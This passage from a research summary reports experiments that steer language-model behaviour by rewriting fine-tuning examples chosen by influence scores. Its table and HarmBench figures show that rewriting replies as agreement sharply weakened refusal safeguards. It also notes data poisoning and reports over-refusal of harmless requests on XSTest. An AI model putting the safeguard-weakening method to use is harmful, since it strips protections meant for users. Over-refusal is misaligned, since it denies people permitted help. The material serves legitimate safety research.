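| Replace replies with refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Replace replies with agreement | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Deleting random examples changed the score more than deleting either influential group, so any real effect of deletion was too small to separate from the variation between runs. Choosing examples by influence clearly helped when the new replies were refusals. When the new replies agreed to comply, the choice hardly mattered on this benchmark, because random examples weakened the safeguards almost as much. It did matter on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where replies that agreed to comply lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 with the high-ranked group and to 0.631 with random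 examples.

Teaching the model to refuse lowered its score on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the team rewrote the high-ranked group as refusals, but only to 0.504 when it rewrote random examples. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals of harmless requests. But the score also fell to 0.252 when the team rewrote the group as agreement, so it probably reflects more than one kind of error. Teaching abstention had smaller side effects. The gains were largest on the kinds of unanswerable question that the team had used as queries, and OLMo2-1B lost about as much accuracy in school maths after random rewriting as after influence-guided rewriting.

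Influence scores can also guide data poisoning, but Luo and colleagues report that its reliable effects have been confined to vision models.

### Using a small model to choose the data

To save compute, Coalson's and Luo's teams both tried calculating influence scores on a smaller model than the one they wanted to change. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one processor with Llama-3.2-1B, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other ways of reducing compute. Changing the model that selected the tokens altered the final toxicity score by at most 0.044.

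Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for their other three models. This generally worked better than random selection, and sometimes better than the larger model's own ranking. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-ranked examples, far more than the 2.5% expected by chance. Rewriting a group of examples can evidently succeed even when two models' rankings differ on most of them.
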